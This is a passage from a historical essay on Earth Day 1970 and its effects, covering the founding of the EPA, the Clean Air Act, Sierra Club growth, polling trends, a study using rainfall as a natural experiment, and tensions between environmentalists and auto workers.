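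The supersonic airliner, which environmentalists opposed because of its noise and pollution, is probably the best evidence that the election changed what Congress did. In the spring of 1970 the House kept $290 million for two prototypes by a margin of only 14 votes, and in March 1971 Congress ended the funding. Seven members changing sides would have tied the first vote, and seven of the Dirty Dozen had since left. This suggests an election effect only if all seven had supported the plane and their successors opposed it. The plane also looked like a poor investment, which gave members another reason to change their minds.

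### Nixon, his rivals and the new agency

Hayes also has a story about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which he heard from John Ehrlichman, a former Nixon aide who had gone to prison over the Watergate scandal. The two had dinner after Ehrlichman got out, because one of his sons was working for Hayes as a paralegal.

In the story, Nixon looked out at a large crowd on the Mall in Washington on Earth Day. He then saw Mayor John Lindsay on television, addressing a much larger crowd in New York, and said that he had to become a player in this somehow. Ehrlichman reminded him that a commission on government organization, chaired by the businessman Roy Ash, had proposed an environmental agency. The agency would take over pollution work that several departments were already doing, so it would cost little. According to Ehrlichman, Nixon decided that day to create it.

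This is Hayes's memory of what Ehrlichman remembered, told half a century after the event, and Hayes has an obvious reason to like it. The dates also don't fit, because the Ash commission's memorandum recommending the agency is from 29 April, a week after Nixon supposedly heard about it as a finished proposal. Ehrlichman may have known what the commission was going to recommend, or merged two conversations. In any case, the idea was not new, since members of Congress introduced 28 House bills and five Senate bills on reorganizing environmental work in the first four months of 1970.

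The political motive in the story is easier to believe. Nixon had almost no record on the environment when he took office and had barely mentioned it in his campaign, according to Distillations. He was courting conservative white Southerners, which put his support among liberal Republicans at risk. Lindsay was one of the most glamorous liberal Republicans and a mayor who could fill Fifth Avenue, so he was a real rival for those voters.

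Senator Edmund Muskie was a more serious threat, because Nixon thought he might have to run against Muskie in 1972. Muskie had worked on air and water pollution for years as chairman of a Senate subcommittee. Michael McCloskey believes that Nixon sent Congress his February 1970 message so that Muskie would not be the only candidate to benefit from the issue. If so, the two men were competing over pollution before Earth Day, and the crowds gave them more reason to compete.

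Muskie was under pressure from his own side too. In the spring of 1970 a task force backed by Ralph Nader questioned his commitment to the environment. *Representative Hechler Hits Unjustified Criticism of Dedicated Legislator* (Hathaway, 1970) shows how indignant Muskie's allies were. But Muskie had good reasons to write a tough bill, since Nader had just called him too soft and he might soon be running against a president with an environmental program. This rivalry probably mattered more than any list of House members.

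The EPA combined the government's work on air pollution, water pollution, pesticides and radiation. The move was especially important for pesticides, because the Department of Agriculture had registered them, and its main job was helping farmers produce more. In 1970 the Sierra Club and four other groups sued the department over DDT, and an appeals court gave the secretary 30 days to suspend its use or explain why not, the Sierra Club Bulletin (1970) reported in June. In 1972 the EPA banned most uses of DDT.

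### Why health made a strong law

Under the weak Air Quality Act of 1967, the states were supposed to set limits on air pollution. By 1970, according to McCloskey, none had done so. The Clean Air Act gave the job to the EPA. For each common pollutant, the agency had to decide what concentration people could breathe without harm, then set a national limit for outdoor air below that level to leave a margin of safety. The states had to write plans for meeting these limits by a deadline. Builders of new industrial plants had to use the best available controls, and carmakers had to cut exhaust emissions by 90 percent in five years.

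The limit thus depended on what lungs could tolerate, regardless of what factories said they could afford. The fallout campaigners in St. Louis had made the same kind of argument using children's teeth. Voters could accept this argument without loving wilderness or ever having seen any. Because the limit was a number with a deadline, anyone with a monitor could check whether the government had kept its promise.

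A single national limit also helped steel towns. A company could have threatened to leave a state that tightened its rules alone, but the new law held every state to the same standard. The law did less for people whose exposure didn't come from outdoor air, such as the children in St. Louis who were swallowing lead paint at home.

The main objection was cost. In May 1971 the US Chamber of Commerce warned that the antipollution laws might cause whole industries to collapse, and mentioned the effect on carmakers in particular, according to Environmental History's *Seventies 1970-79*. The Chamber exaggerated, but Congress had ordered the 90 percent cut before anyone knew quite how carmakers would achieve it, and the government later postponed the deadline. A postponed deadline is still more useful to campaigners than none, because the company has to keep asking for more time.

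### Members and new groups

The Sierra Club grew from about 16,000 members in 1960 to 79,000 in February 1969 and 131,000 at the end of 1971. McCloskey attributes the later growth largely to the surge in media coverage in the months before Earth Day, when the club was already well known.

His annual figures suggest that Earth Day sped up growth that had already begun. Membership rose by 23 percent in 1969, almost 30 percent in 1970 and 23 percent in 1971. These rates don't quite fit his totals, so they are probably rough. If the club had grown by 23 percent in 1970 too, it would have ended that year with only about 6,000 fewer members. That difference is tiny compared with the millions who took part in Earth Day, though most of them were schoolchildren.

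Other old groups gained less. McCloskey says the Izaak Walton League never took up the new issues and so never grew. This is odd for a group that had surveyed the nation's water pollution in 1927, and he may be a little unfair to a competitor. In 1962 the League's rivals had been small enough for one rich donor to matter a great deal. By 1971 the Sierra Club was supporting itself on dues, as membership revenue more than doubled and made up for the collapse in book sales.

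Several new organizations took on work that the clubs rarely or never did. The Natural Resources Defense Council, founded in 1970, specialized in law. Environmental Action lobbied Congress and joined the auto workers' union in supporting Muskie's version of the Clean Air Act. The League of Conservation Voters, also founded in 1970, raised money for candidates. Its letterhead listed David Brower, who had left the Sierra Club in 1969 and started Friends of the Earth, and Doug Scott, who had organized the Michigan teach-in.

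None of these groups needed a mass membership to be effective. Environmental Action, which grew directly out of the Earth Day office, had 22,000 members at its peak in 1979, about a third of the number of names on the 1970 mailing list. The Environmental Defense Fund, founded in 1967, relied on lawsuits, which require a lawyer and a plaintiff but not a large membership. According to Time's *Sue the Bastards*, it won court orders against federal dams and then planned to hire a specialist in public health hazards such as lead from car exhausts. Lawyers who had started with rivers and wildlife were moving toward urban problems.

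### The Sierra Club changes its agenda

McCloskey recalls that the club's agenda "grew a hundredfold" almost overnight, to include pollution, public health, population, energy and transport. The club's magazine from the time shows a slower change. In March 1970 an article in the Sierra Club Bulletin (1970) argued that the "old" and "new" conservation had common roots and a common purpose, and credited the older groups with helping to define the new issues. This reassured members who had joined for the mountains, but the credit was rather generous to the club, because its board had discussed general pollution only once before 1969.

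By June the magazine was running an admiring article about William Scott, the Illinois attorney general, who was suing steel companies for polluting Lake Michigan. Illinois had, in the article's words, "no sculptured Yosemite", and the club would once have had little interest in it. The same issue had a long piece on the Everglades and an account of a ski trip in the Sierra Nevada.

McCloskey wrote in his editorial in that issue that the environmental movement now included consumer advocates, public health workers, pacifists and others as well as conservationists, and that nobody could claim to speak for all of them. Many newcomers distrusted the club's methods. Some thought people had to change how they lived before any law would help, and some distrusted every large institution, including the Sierra Club. McCloskey hoped to learn from them but thought "hard choices" might have to follow.

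At the end of the year the club's president, Phillip Berry, turned to the oil companies and air pollution, and warned members that the oil industry was much richer than the lumber companies they were used to fighting (Berry 1970). Yet in January 1971 the club's magazine still carried the motto "to explore, enjoy, and protect the nation's scenic resources". McCloskey acknowledges that the club was not yet active on clean air when Congress passed the Clean Air Act. The country's best-known conservation club therefore had little to do with the movement's most important law of 1970. It joined the cause afterwards and gave it a large organization that could defend such laws.

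### Elections after the Dirty Dozen

The success of the Dirty Dozen campaign put pressure on the Sierra Club to endorse candidates. The board unanimously decided not to, and Berry explained why in the Sierra Club Bulletin's *Conservationists and the Political Thicket* (1971). Few politicians had perfect records, and a recent winner of one of the club's awards had led the supporters of the supersonic airliner. The club also needed friends in both parties. It had already lost the right to receive tax-deductible gifts because of its lobbying, and taking part in elections would have made its income taxable too. Members who wanted to campaign could do so through other groups.

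The League of Conservation Voters was one of these. In 1972 it gave almost $70,000, and its main target was Wayne Aspinall of Colorado, the chairman of the House Interior Committee, who had held up parks and wilderness bills for years. Alan Merson, his opponent in the Democratic primary, got more than half his budget from environmentalists and won by nearly 2,000 votes. Aspinall blamed his loss on the new boundaries of his district. Merson then lost the general election to a Republican.

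The League of Conservation Voters' *Election Report*, which is more careful than most accounts of 1970, says that 43 of the League's 57 endorsed candidates won in November but warns against reading much into this, since most were already in office. Its main finding is that environmental candidates did well when they clearly differed from their opponents on the environment, and badly when an opponent claimed to agree with them or changed the subject. For example, Governor Russell Peterson of Delaware had introduced a popular ban on new heavy industry along the coast but had also raised taxes. His opponent claimed to support the coastal law, attacked the taxes and narrowly won.

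The League had an interest in blaming its defeats on other issues. Referendums are a better test, because voters decide one question at a time. In California, power companies, oil companies and property developers spent over $1 million opposing a proposal to restrict building on the coast, while conservationists spent $120,000. The proposal passed with 55 percent of the vote.

The threat to jobs did not always work either. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman from Wisconsin, supported strict enforcement of the Clean Air Act's deadlines for cars, although American Motors had its largest plant in his district. His opponent ran a major advertising campaign accusing him of being callous toward auto workers, but Aspin kept his seat.

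## Did Earth Day have lasting effects? Polls and the weather study

In 1965 the pollster George Gallup gave a sample of Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should attend to most in the next year or two. Only 17 percent chose "reducing pollution of air and water", which came ninth, just behind highway safety. Gallup repeated the question in late April 1970, just after Earth Day. Pollution came second, chosen by 53 percent and three points behind crime, according to *Environment an Enduring Concern*, an article from about 1977 by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future.

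The 36-point rise is weaker evidence of Earth Day's effect than it looks. Gallup apparently didn't ask the question between the two polls, so the rise could have come at any time in those five years. He also asked it the second time while the publicity was fresh, so we can't tell from the answers whether the concern lasted.

### How much of the rise came before Earth Day

Another question is more useful because pollsters asked it almost every year. They asked people how serious air or water pollution was in their own area, compared with other parts of the country. The economist Julian Simon printed the results in *A Dying Planet?*, a 1993 draft chapter attacking the environmental movement. Simon doesn't name the pollster, but the wording matches a series by the Opinion Research Corporation of Princeton. The figures are the percentages of people who answered "very serious" or "somewhat serious".

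| Year | Air pollution | Water pollution |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 28 | 35 |
| 1966 | 48 | 49 |
| 1967 | 53 | 52 |
| 1968 | 55 | 58 |
| 1970 | 69 | 74 |

Worry about air pollution rose by 41 points over the five years, 27 of them by 1968. Worry about water pollution rose by 39 points, 23 of them by 1968. So about two-thirds of the rise for air, and three-fifths for water, came before Senator Nelson proposed a teach-in. The chapter doesn't give the month of the 1970 survey, so some of the remaining rise may also have come before Earth Day.

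Opinion Research's polls for the White House give a very different impression. Only 1 percent of the public thought protecting the environment was important in May 1969, compared with 25 percent in May 1971. *Earth Day Recollections* (Whitaker 1988), a memoir by the Nixon aide responsible for environmental policy, reports both figures. The 1969 figure is puzzling, because more than half the country had called local pollution serious a year earlier.

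The two questions probably measured different things. In *Attitudes Toward the Environment Twenty-Five Years After Earth Day*, a talk on 25 years of polling, Bowman (1996) uses the researcher Robert Cameron Mitchell's distinction between salience and strength of opinion. Salience is how much immediate personal interest people have in an issue. Strength of opinion is how far they regard it as a national concern and want it solved. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem themselves, and the 1 percent result suggests that the White House polls did something similar. A man in 1969 could think his local river was filthy and still name Vietnam or the price of food as the most important problem.

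Strength of opinion therefore rose mostly between 1965 and 1968, while salience rose mostly after the middle of 1969. Whitaker reports that air and water pollution moved from tenth place in Gallup's rankings in the summer of 1969 to fifth in the summer of 1970, which supports the later date for salience. Earth Day took place within that year and may well have helped make pollution a priority, but it can't have caused the complaints about pollution, which were already common.

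Hazel Erskine, who collected the early polls in 1972, called the change "a miracle of public opinion". Simon's explanation was more hostile. Pollution was no worse in 1970 than in 1965, so he concluded that the news media had frightened people. He also cited a 1990 poll in which 84 percent called pollution a serious and worsening problem for the country, but only 42 percent said so of their own area. He argued that if people worry most about places they know only from television, television is probably misleading them.

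This is a fair warning about questions on the state of the nation. It applies less well to the 1960s, because the question in the table was about people's own area, where they could see the smoke. Even if the smoke hadn't got worse, people could have worried more because they had learned it was dangerous, and they had many chances to learn this in the years after *Silent Spring*. The press surely exaggerated at times, but these polls can't show how much of the worry came from exaggeration and how much from accurate information.

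### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

In 1972 Anthony Downs, an economist, predicted that the excitement would pass. His article "Up and Down with Ecology" described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Before the public notices, the problem exists and may already be bad, but only experts and campaigners care about it.
2. A crisis alarms the public, which also becomes very enthusiastic about solving the problem.
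3. People realize how much a solution would cost.
4. Public interest gradually declines.
5. The problem enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest", a phrase that the political scientist Matthew Cahn quotes.

Downs used the environment as his example, but the conservative blog Power Line points out that he expected its cycle to last longer than most.

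Polls about which problems mattered most to people soon supported his view. From 1970 the Harris poll asked people to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the next president or Congress to do something about. Mentions of pollution fell sharply after 1970, and by 1977 most people named the cost of living and unemployment instead. Between January 1994 and January 1995, CBS News and the *New York Times* asked people ten times to name the most important problem, and at least 1 percent named the environment in only one of those polls.

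Strength of opinion did not follow the cycle. The share of people who told Harris that air pollution was a "very serious" problem rose from 34 percent in 1973 to 66 percent in the fall of 1976, and for water pollution it rose from 40 to 67 percent. Resources for the Future's *The Public Speaks Again* reports that 59 percent in 1976 believed the country had made progress against pollution, up from 50 percent in 1972, so people were not simply unaware of the new laws. Evidently many people thought that the government was cleaning up the air and that the air was still very bad.

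People also became somewhat more willing to pay for environmental protection. In a May 1971 Opinion Research poll, three-quarters of the public said they would accept small price increases for pollution control, but six in ten opposed large ones. *Public opinion and pollution*, a review of polls from the time, found that people would rather pay through the price of polluting products than through their taxes. In 1977, 68 percent thought protecting the environment was more important than keeping prices and taxes down, up from 60 percent in 1975.

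Support for the environment was weaker when polls set it against jobs or energy. When Opinion Research asked in 1977 whether it was more important to cut pollution greatly or to expand production and jobs, 42 percent chose production and jobs, 29 percent cutting pollution, and 18 percent both. That summer people told CBS and the *Times*, by 48 to 41 percent, that they would accept laxer air pollution laws to get more coal. These people had noticed the costs, as in Downs's third stage, and wanted some relief from them. But they had not turned against the cause. In 1977 only 11 percent of the public thought the country was spending too much on the environment, four points more than in 1973.

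Resources for the Future argues that people stopped mentioning pollution mainly because other issues had become more urgent. This explanation is not quite what Downs predicted. After 1972, inflation, unemployment and the energy crisis got a great deal of news coverage, while the environment got little prominent coverage apart from the occasional oil spill. Later polls also fit poorly with a steady decline in support. Dunlap and Scarce (1991), in *Environmental problems and protection*, found that support had persisted and then risen substantially. In Gallup's polls, the share who put the environment ahead of economic growth rose from 61 percent in 1984 to 71 percent in 1990.

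Even a brief peak of public attention can lead to lasting government agencies. The political scientists Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood found in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) that the government creates and reorganizes agencies most actively during or just after the peak of public concern. The Environmental Protection Agency, which opened in December 1970, fits this pattern well, and it kept operating after voters had begun to worry about inflation.

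None of these polls can show whether Earth Day caused the lasting support, because we can't compare the United States with a version of it that had no Earth Day. One result from 1977 suggests it may have. Among people aged 18 to 29, who had been roughly 11 to 22 on Earth Day, 39 percent chose cutting pollution over jobs, ten points more than the public as a whole. But young adults might have leaned that way anyway. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare young people who had a good Earth Day with others who had a poor one.

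### Rain on 22 April 1970

Hungerman and Moorthy used the weather to make that comparison. As in Albion, a successful event may only show that a town already cared about the environment, but rain could spoil a river clean-up in any town. A study like this is called a natural experiment because it uses a chance event instead of random assignment.

The two economists took each county's rainfall on Earth Day and subtracted its average for 22 April between 1968 and 1990, so a county counted as unlucky only if it was wetter than usual. The weather was good in much of the country, but the Northeast and the northern plains got more rain, and nearly every state had some.

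They then checked whether the rainy counties already differed from the dry ones in income, schooling, employment, race and other characteristics. Chance alone would produce combined differences this large about one time in six. That is reassuring, though counties can also differ in ways that a census doesn't record.

For opinions they used the General Social Survey, a large national survey. In every round from 1977 to 1993 it asked whether the country was spending too little, about the right amount or too much on "improving and protecting the environment". Hungerman and Moorthy scored these answers 1, 2 and 3, so a higher score means more opposition to spending. In simplified form, their model is:

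opposition = constant + φ × (extra rain on 22 April 1970) + effects of age, schooling, race, sex and survey year + error

The number φ (phi) is the change in opposition that goes with each extra tenth of a millimeter of rain. For people who were under 20 on Earth Day, it was about 0.0013. Rainfall had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varied from county to county, of about 40 tenths of a millimeter, or 4 mm. The standard deviation of the opinion score was 0.64. The main result follows in two steps:

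- 40 × 0.0013 = 0.052 points on the three-point scale
- 0.052 ÷ 0.64 = about 0.08 standard deviations

If everyone whose answer changed moved by one step, for example from "too little" to "about right", then 4 mm more rain changed the answers of about five people in a hundred. About 74 percent of this age group said "too little", so that must have remained the usual answer in rainy places too. The estimate of 0.08 comes from a model that accounts for rain on other days in April 1970, and it falls to about 0.06 when the model includes only Earth Day's rain.

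The spending question is a rather loose measure. Bowman warns against taking it literally, because Americans also say the country spends too little on crime, schools and health. The answers show general sympathy for the environment and don't commit anyone to a tax increase. But general sympathy is a reasonable thing to measure in a study of whether a day in childhood left a lasting attitude.

The best part of the study is its comparison of rain on Earth Day with rain on other days. If people in rainy counties were less concerned about the environment for some hidden reason, rain on 20 or 25 April should also predict their opinions. In the model for the younger group, only 22 April stood out from the days around it. Hungerman and Moorthy also tested about 500 imaginary Earth Days, using rainfall on other April days from 1968 to 1990. Only 2.4 percent of these had a larger effect on the younger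 group's opposition score than the real Earth Day.

### Cleaner air and healthier babies?

Hungerman and Moorthy applied the same method to air pollution and newborn babies. The table gives the size of each effect for one standard deviation more rain, and the share of imaginary Earth Days that gave a larger effect. (They ran this test on a version of the model with extra controls, which mostly gives smaller effects than those in the middle column.)

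| Outcome | Effect of more rain | Imaginary days with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to spending, under 20 in 1970 | 0.08 standard deviations more | 2.4% |
| Opposition to spending, all ages | no stable direction | 36.4% |
| Carbon monoxide in the air, 1970–1988 | 0.086 standard deviations more | 8% |
| Births with abnormalities, 1980–1988 | 0.13 standard deviations more | 1.2% |

Carbon monoxide comes largely from vehicles. The readings cover between 200 and a little over 300 counties in most years. An extra 2.5 mm of rain, one standard deviation in those counties, was associated with 0.115 parts per million more carbon monoxide. Average levels fell by about 2.8 parts per million over the period, so the effect is about one twenty-fifth of that decline.

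The rain had no effect on ozone, nitrogen dioxide, sulfur dioxide or airborne particles. Hungerman and Moorthy had expected this, because these pollutants can come from distant sources or from activities that volunteers would hardly affect. Ozone, for instance, can travel hundreds of miles on the wind, so a county's drivers have little control over it. The lack of an effect on ozone fits their explanation, but it would also be expected if the carbon monoxide result were a fluke. With the extra controls, that result is not statistically significant at the usual level.

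The size of the effect is also hard to explain. One standard deviation more rain on Earth Day was associated with about 8 percent more carbon monoxide in 1975. People who had been under 20 on Earth Day made up about a quarter of drivers in 1975. If they alone accounted for the difference, those in the drier counties would have had to pollute about a third less than those in the rainier ones. Hungerman and Moorthy consider this plausible, since emissions from the average car fell by 40 percent between 1970 and 1975. But cleaner cars were on sale everywhere, and a few millimeters of rain on one day seem unlikely to have had so much influence on who bought them. A better explanation might be that some towns set up a bus service or a local pollution campaign after a successful Earth Day, but the study has no data on either.

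The birth records cover almost every baby born in the country. About 1 percent had a congenital abnormality, meaning one present at birth. In the model that compares days in April, 4 mm more rain on Earth Day raised that rate by about 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one extra case per thousand births. Births from 1969 to 1971 showed no clear link with the rain, so the rainy counties did not already have higher rates. Hungerman and Moorthy found no reliable effect on birth weight.

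This result passes the test of imaginary days much better than the carbon monoxide result does, which is a problem for the idea that cleaner air links Earth Day to healthier babies. The University of Notre Dame's press announcement, *Study of Earth Day at 50*, mentions Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis as examples of the abnormalities. Cystic fibrosis is an odd example, because it is inherited and cleaner air could not prevent it. The finding about births may be real, but nobody has shown how a day of clean-ups could have produced it.

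### What the rain can and can't tell us

The argument depends on rain having kept people away or spoiled their events. That is common sense, and newspapers reported events that bad weather had disrupted, but there is little direct evidence. It comes mainly from a 1973 survey that asked 1,308 young adults whether they had ever taken part in a demonstration, protest march or sit-in. Only 48 reported one in 1970. Some of those were probably protesting about Cambodia or Kent State, and many people who had picked up litter on Earth Day would not have called it a demonstration.

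In most versions of the analysis, 4 mm of rain lowered the share who reported protesting in 1970 by a little under one percentage point, but in the simplest version it made no difference. The respondents were also about 22 or 23 on Earth Day, since they had been high school seniors in 1965, whereas the lasting effect on opinion appears among people under 20. Larger surveys from 2002 to 2014 show that rain reduces environmental volunteering, but they cover much later Earth Days.

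It is surprising that rain changed the opinions of about five people in a hundred if it really kept only about one in a hundred away. The survey may have missed most of the effect on attendance. Rain could also have made events shorter or duller without keeping people away. This seems especially likely for schoolchildren, who made up about half the participants and were in class anyway. A teacher who canceled a walk along the river could have taught about pollution indoors instead. In that case the study mostly compares children who went outside with children who stayed inside.

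For all ages together, the result is weak and unstable. In the simplest version, more rain went with more opposition to environmental spending, but the direction reversed when Hungerman and Moorthy added controls such as county income and population. More than a third of the imaginary Earth Days gave a larger effect than the real one. The effect was strongest among people of school age and gradually weakened once the sample included those over about 15. Many adults may have followed Earth Day on television, where local rain would have made little difference.

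Another problem is that the survey recorded where people lived when they were interviewed, which could be 20 years after Earth Day. For people who had since moved from another state, the rain in their new county doesn't show what weather they had on Earth Day. Yet the estimated effect for them was about as large as for people who had stayed in the same city, although both estimates are imprecise. Hungerman and Moorthy suggest that a good Earth Day may have changed a whole community, which then attracted or influenced newcomers. This is possible, but it is a different claim from saying that children remembered a sunny Earth Day.

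A larger limit would remain even with perfect data, because the study compares places within one national event. Children in rainy and dry counties saw the same television news, and the same Clean Air Act applied to both. If Earth Day had raised every child's support for environmental protection by the same amount, the comparison would show no effect. Hungerman and Moorthy acknowledge that their estimates leave out national benefits. The comparison also can't show whether good events raised support or canceled ones disappointed people and lowered it.

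Hungerman told the University of Notre Dame that the results contradict the usual view that Earth Day's effects on attitudes quickly disappeared. There is fairly good evidence that local weather on the day made a small difference to people who were at school in 1970, and that it lasted into adulthood. Denis Hayes concluded that organizers should work hard and also hope for sunny weather.

### Affluence, disasters and rival politicians

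The polls support Rome's objection that affluence doesn't explain the timing of the environmental movement. Whitaker thought the movement "probably bloomed at the time it did mainly because of affluence". Prosperity gave Americans spare money and long weekends, and it produced a large, college-educated upper middle class that wanted to be involved in causes. But worry about local air pollution rose by 20 points between 1965 and 1966, and the country did not become that much richer in a year. Worry rose again between 1973 and 1976, when inflation and unemployment were leaving many families worse off.

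Concern about pollution wasn't limited to affluent families either, though they may have supplied many of the volunteers and donors. On the 1977 question about jobs, 36 percent of nonwhite respondents chose cutting pollution, compared with 29 percent of the whole sample.

The Santa Barbara oil spill of January 1969 helped give Nelson the idea for Earth Day, but it explains less about public opinion. Most of the rise in worry about local pollution had come by 1968, before the spill. In the White House poll of May 1969, about four months after the spill, only 1 percent of the public thought the environment important. People may have been upset by the spill, but by then few put the environment ahead of other national problems.

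The spill may have mattered more through the politicians and organizers it affected. Rome argues that politicians were "leaders as well as followers" on the environment. Schlesinger and Galbraith's case for more public goods gained force after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, when many Americans wondered whether they had become too comfortable. Pollution was a regular example in the debate that followed. The largest jump in the polls came in the mid-1960s, when Johnson was signing his air and water laws. This is consistent with politicians having led opinion, though politicians and the public may both have been responding to the same local campaigns.

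Whitaker recalls that in the 1968 presidential election, neither Nixon nor his opponent, Hubert Humphrey, gave the environment more than lip service, and that Nixon's staff couldn't remember a single question about it from the national press. More than half the public already thought local pollution was serious, but neither candidate thought the issue would win votes. Whitaker believes a President Humphrey would have been just as unprepared for what followed.

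As the environment began to gain public attention, politicians of both parties competed to champion it. Mackinac Center's *Earth Day Thirty Years Later* (2000) quotes Governor Ronald Reagan of California condemning the "bulldozer mentality of the past" in February 1970, two months before Earth Day. Nixon sent Congress his message on the environment that month, partly to keep up with Senator Muskie. News coverage of their speeches probably drew more attention to the issue, which gave other politicians a reason to speak.

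This competition explains the sudden rise in salience in 1969 and 1970 better than affluence or the oil spill does, but it is hard to separate from Earth Day. Nelson was one of the competing politicians, and two-thirds of Congress gave speeches on the day he had chosen. Without Earth Day, Nixon and Muskie would still have had reasons to compete over pollution, and salience might have risen anyway, perhaps more slowly. But their rivalry can't easily explain why opinions in 1985 would depend on where it had rained on 22 April 1970.

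## Who stayed in the movement after 1970

The movement lost many of its firmest supporters soon after Earth Day. In a thesis at Michigan State University, Kenneth Hornback classed 16.6 percent of the public as biased in the movement's favor in 1970, but only 9.8 percent in 1972. Polls from the later 1970s showed that general sympathy lasted much better. Many Americans evidently still wanted cleaner air but didn't feel particularly attached to the people campaigning for it.

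Critics often called the movement's members an elite. This was somewhat true of the members, but much less true of the public that agreed with them.

### The public that agreed

In *The Social Bases of Environmental Concern* (1980), Van Liere and Dunlap reviewed 21 American studies from the 1970s to find out what kinds of people worried most about the environment. Most of the studies reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in people's concern that a characteristic accounts for. If the correlation between schooling and concern were 0.3, schooling would account for 9 percent of those differences.

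| Characteristic | Who was more concerned | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Younger people | Mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Education | The better educated | Mostly 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Political ideology | Liberals | Consistent, often moderate |
| Residence | City people, mainly about local problems | Varied widely |
| Party | Democrats | Weak |
| Occupational prestige | People in higher-status jobs | Very weak |
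| Income | No clear pattern | Some studies positive, some negative |
| Sex | No clear pattern | Mostly under 0.1 |

The most surprising result is that income had little to do with concern for the environment. In national surveys from 1973 to 1976, the correlation between the two never rose above 0.14, which would account for about 2 percent of the differences in concern. In several other studies, people with higher incomes were slightly less concerned. A popular theory had held that concern for the environment was a luxury that came after people had enough food, shelter and security, which would have made richer people clearly more concerned.

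In a 1970 poll in Oregon, city people were much more worried than country people about air pollution in their own community, but only a little more worried about air pollution across the state. This suggests that people who lived with bad air noticed it, whatever they earned.

Even when researchers combined most of these characteristics, they could usually explain only 10 to 15 percent of the differences in concern. Van Liere and Dunlap concluded that concern was spread widely through society. They were probably right, but vague questions would also have produced low correlations. Many of the studies also lumped air pollution together with wildlife and population growth.

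The review left out race because very few researchers had studied it. This is a serious gap, since some of the strongest objections to Earth Day had come from Black leaders. In a 1977 poll, nonwhite respondents were more likely than the public as a whole to put cutting pollution ahead of jobs. This is only one result, but it is evidence against the idea that Black Americans did not care about the environment.

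The review did not establish why young people were more concerned. They may have had less of a stake in the existing economy, in which case they would lose interest as they got jobs and mortgages. Or the events of their youth may have shaped their views for life. Hungerman and Moorthy's study of rain on Earth Day, four decades later, gives the second explanation some support.

### Three charges of elitism

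The members were a narrower group. Sociologists were calling conservation "an upper-middle class social movement" in 1969, and the clubs' old admission rules had done little to encourage anyone else to join. In 1986 Denton Morrison and Riley Dunlap reviewed the evidence, including the 1972 Sierra Club Bulletin article "The Club Looks at Itself". They pointed out that people who called environmentalism elitist could mean three different things.

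- Compositional elitism: environmentalists come from privileged backgrounds. Morrison and Dunlap thought this an exaggeration. Environmentalists were typically above average in income, education and occupation, but so were most political activists, and few environmentalists belonged to the upper class.
- Ideological elitism: environmentalists use reforms as a cover for benefiting themselves or passing costs to others. This might be true in some cases, but there was little evidence that environmentalists consistently pursued their own interests.
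- Impact elitism: the reforms hurt the poor more than the rich, whether or not anyone intends it. Morrison and Dunlap considered this the most important charge and the hardest to assess. They found that environmental reforms had tended to be regressive, meaning that they weighed more heavily on people with less money.

Their answer to the first charge is fair to environmentalists as individuals, who were no more privileged than people active in other causes. But it would have done little to reassure a mill worker who came to a meeting full of lawyers and professors.

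The third charge is hard to assess because costs and benefits can fall on the same people. If pollution controls add the same amount to the price of every car, a janitor pays a larger share of his income than a surgeon. But if the janitor lives beside a freeway, he also gains more from cleaner exhaust. Morrison and Dunlap expected reforms aimed at workplace pollution and toxic waste to do more for the poor, who suffered most from both.

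A movement's membership therefore doesn't reliably show whom its laws will help. Well-off lawyers can win cleaner air for a steel town, while the UAW, a union of factory workers, lobbied for looser limits on air pollution within five years of Earth Day.

### The auto workers and the clean-air deadlines

At the University of Michigan teach-in in March 1970, students put a 1959 Ford on trial for crimes that included "discriminating against the poor". The crowd found it guilty and smashed it with sledgehammers. The car's owner had donated it after buying a new one, according to Air & Space Magazine's *When Michigan Students Put the Car on Trial*. George Coling, one of the organizers, now calls the smashing "quite elitist", because it ignored how much people need transportation.

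The auto workers could easily have taken offense, but a few months later their union signed a resolution with the Sierra Club, Environmental Action and other groups. It asked Congress to make air pollution standards strict enough to force carmakers to phase out the internal combustion engine, even though many of the union's members made their living from it.

Walter Reuther, the union's president, had died by then. His plane crashed on 9 May 1970 on the way to Black Lake, the union's new education center in northern Michigan. His successor, Leonard Woodcock, kept up Reuther's commitment to the environmental cause, according to Rector's *The Spirit of Black Lake*, so Reuther's death probably doesn't explain the union's later break with environmentalists.

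The union's members had never all agreed. In December 1969, auto workers from seven locals helped found the Downriver Anti-Pollution League, two months after the Rouge River caught fire downstream from Ford's factory complex. But in 1970 another local wrote to Senator Philip Hart of Michigan to oppose air pollution regulations, as a letter in the collection Michigan in the World shows. The union was also helping to fight air pollution in Escanaba, a vacation town in the far north of the state. A Black auto worker in Detroit objected to "us getting excited about clean air in Escanaba" while people in the inner city had rats, lead poisoning and uncollected garbage.

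Employers soon found they could set workers against environmentalists by threatening to close plants. In 1971 Chrysler threatened to shut a Detroit foundry with about 3,000 workers if the county enforced the state's air pollution law. Some of the neighbors suing over the foundry's pollution were retired auto workers. Woodcock called such threats "environmental blackmail", and the union lobbied for a law that would let workers sue an employer whose environmental violations had caused a plant to close. Congress passed a bill with this provision, but Nixon vetoed it in 1972.

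A year later, the Arab oil embargo raised fuel prices and reduced car sales. American carmakers laid off more than 300,000 workers, including 175,000 UAW members. Unemployment in Detroit rose from 4 percent in 1968 to 23.6 percent by 1975. The carmakers blamed environmental rules, and Congress began postponing the Clean Air Act's exhaust limits. In May 1975 Woodcock asked the Senate for another delay. When a senator suggested that the car executives had shown poor business sense, Woodcock replied that he was worried about Detroit, not General Motors. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the union had won over liberals in Congress, whom the companies would have found harder to persuade alone.

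Other allies were losing patience too. The civil rights leader Bayard Rustin had helped write a 1967 plan for ending poverty that included cleaning up air and water. In 1975 he complained that environmentalists were militant mainly about wildlife and "their beloved vacation spots" while neglecting the much worse conditions in cities. He still wanted strict controls on corporations, and he objected to the movement's class and racial bias rather than to its cause.

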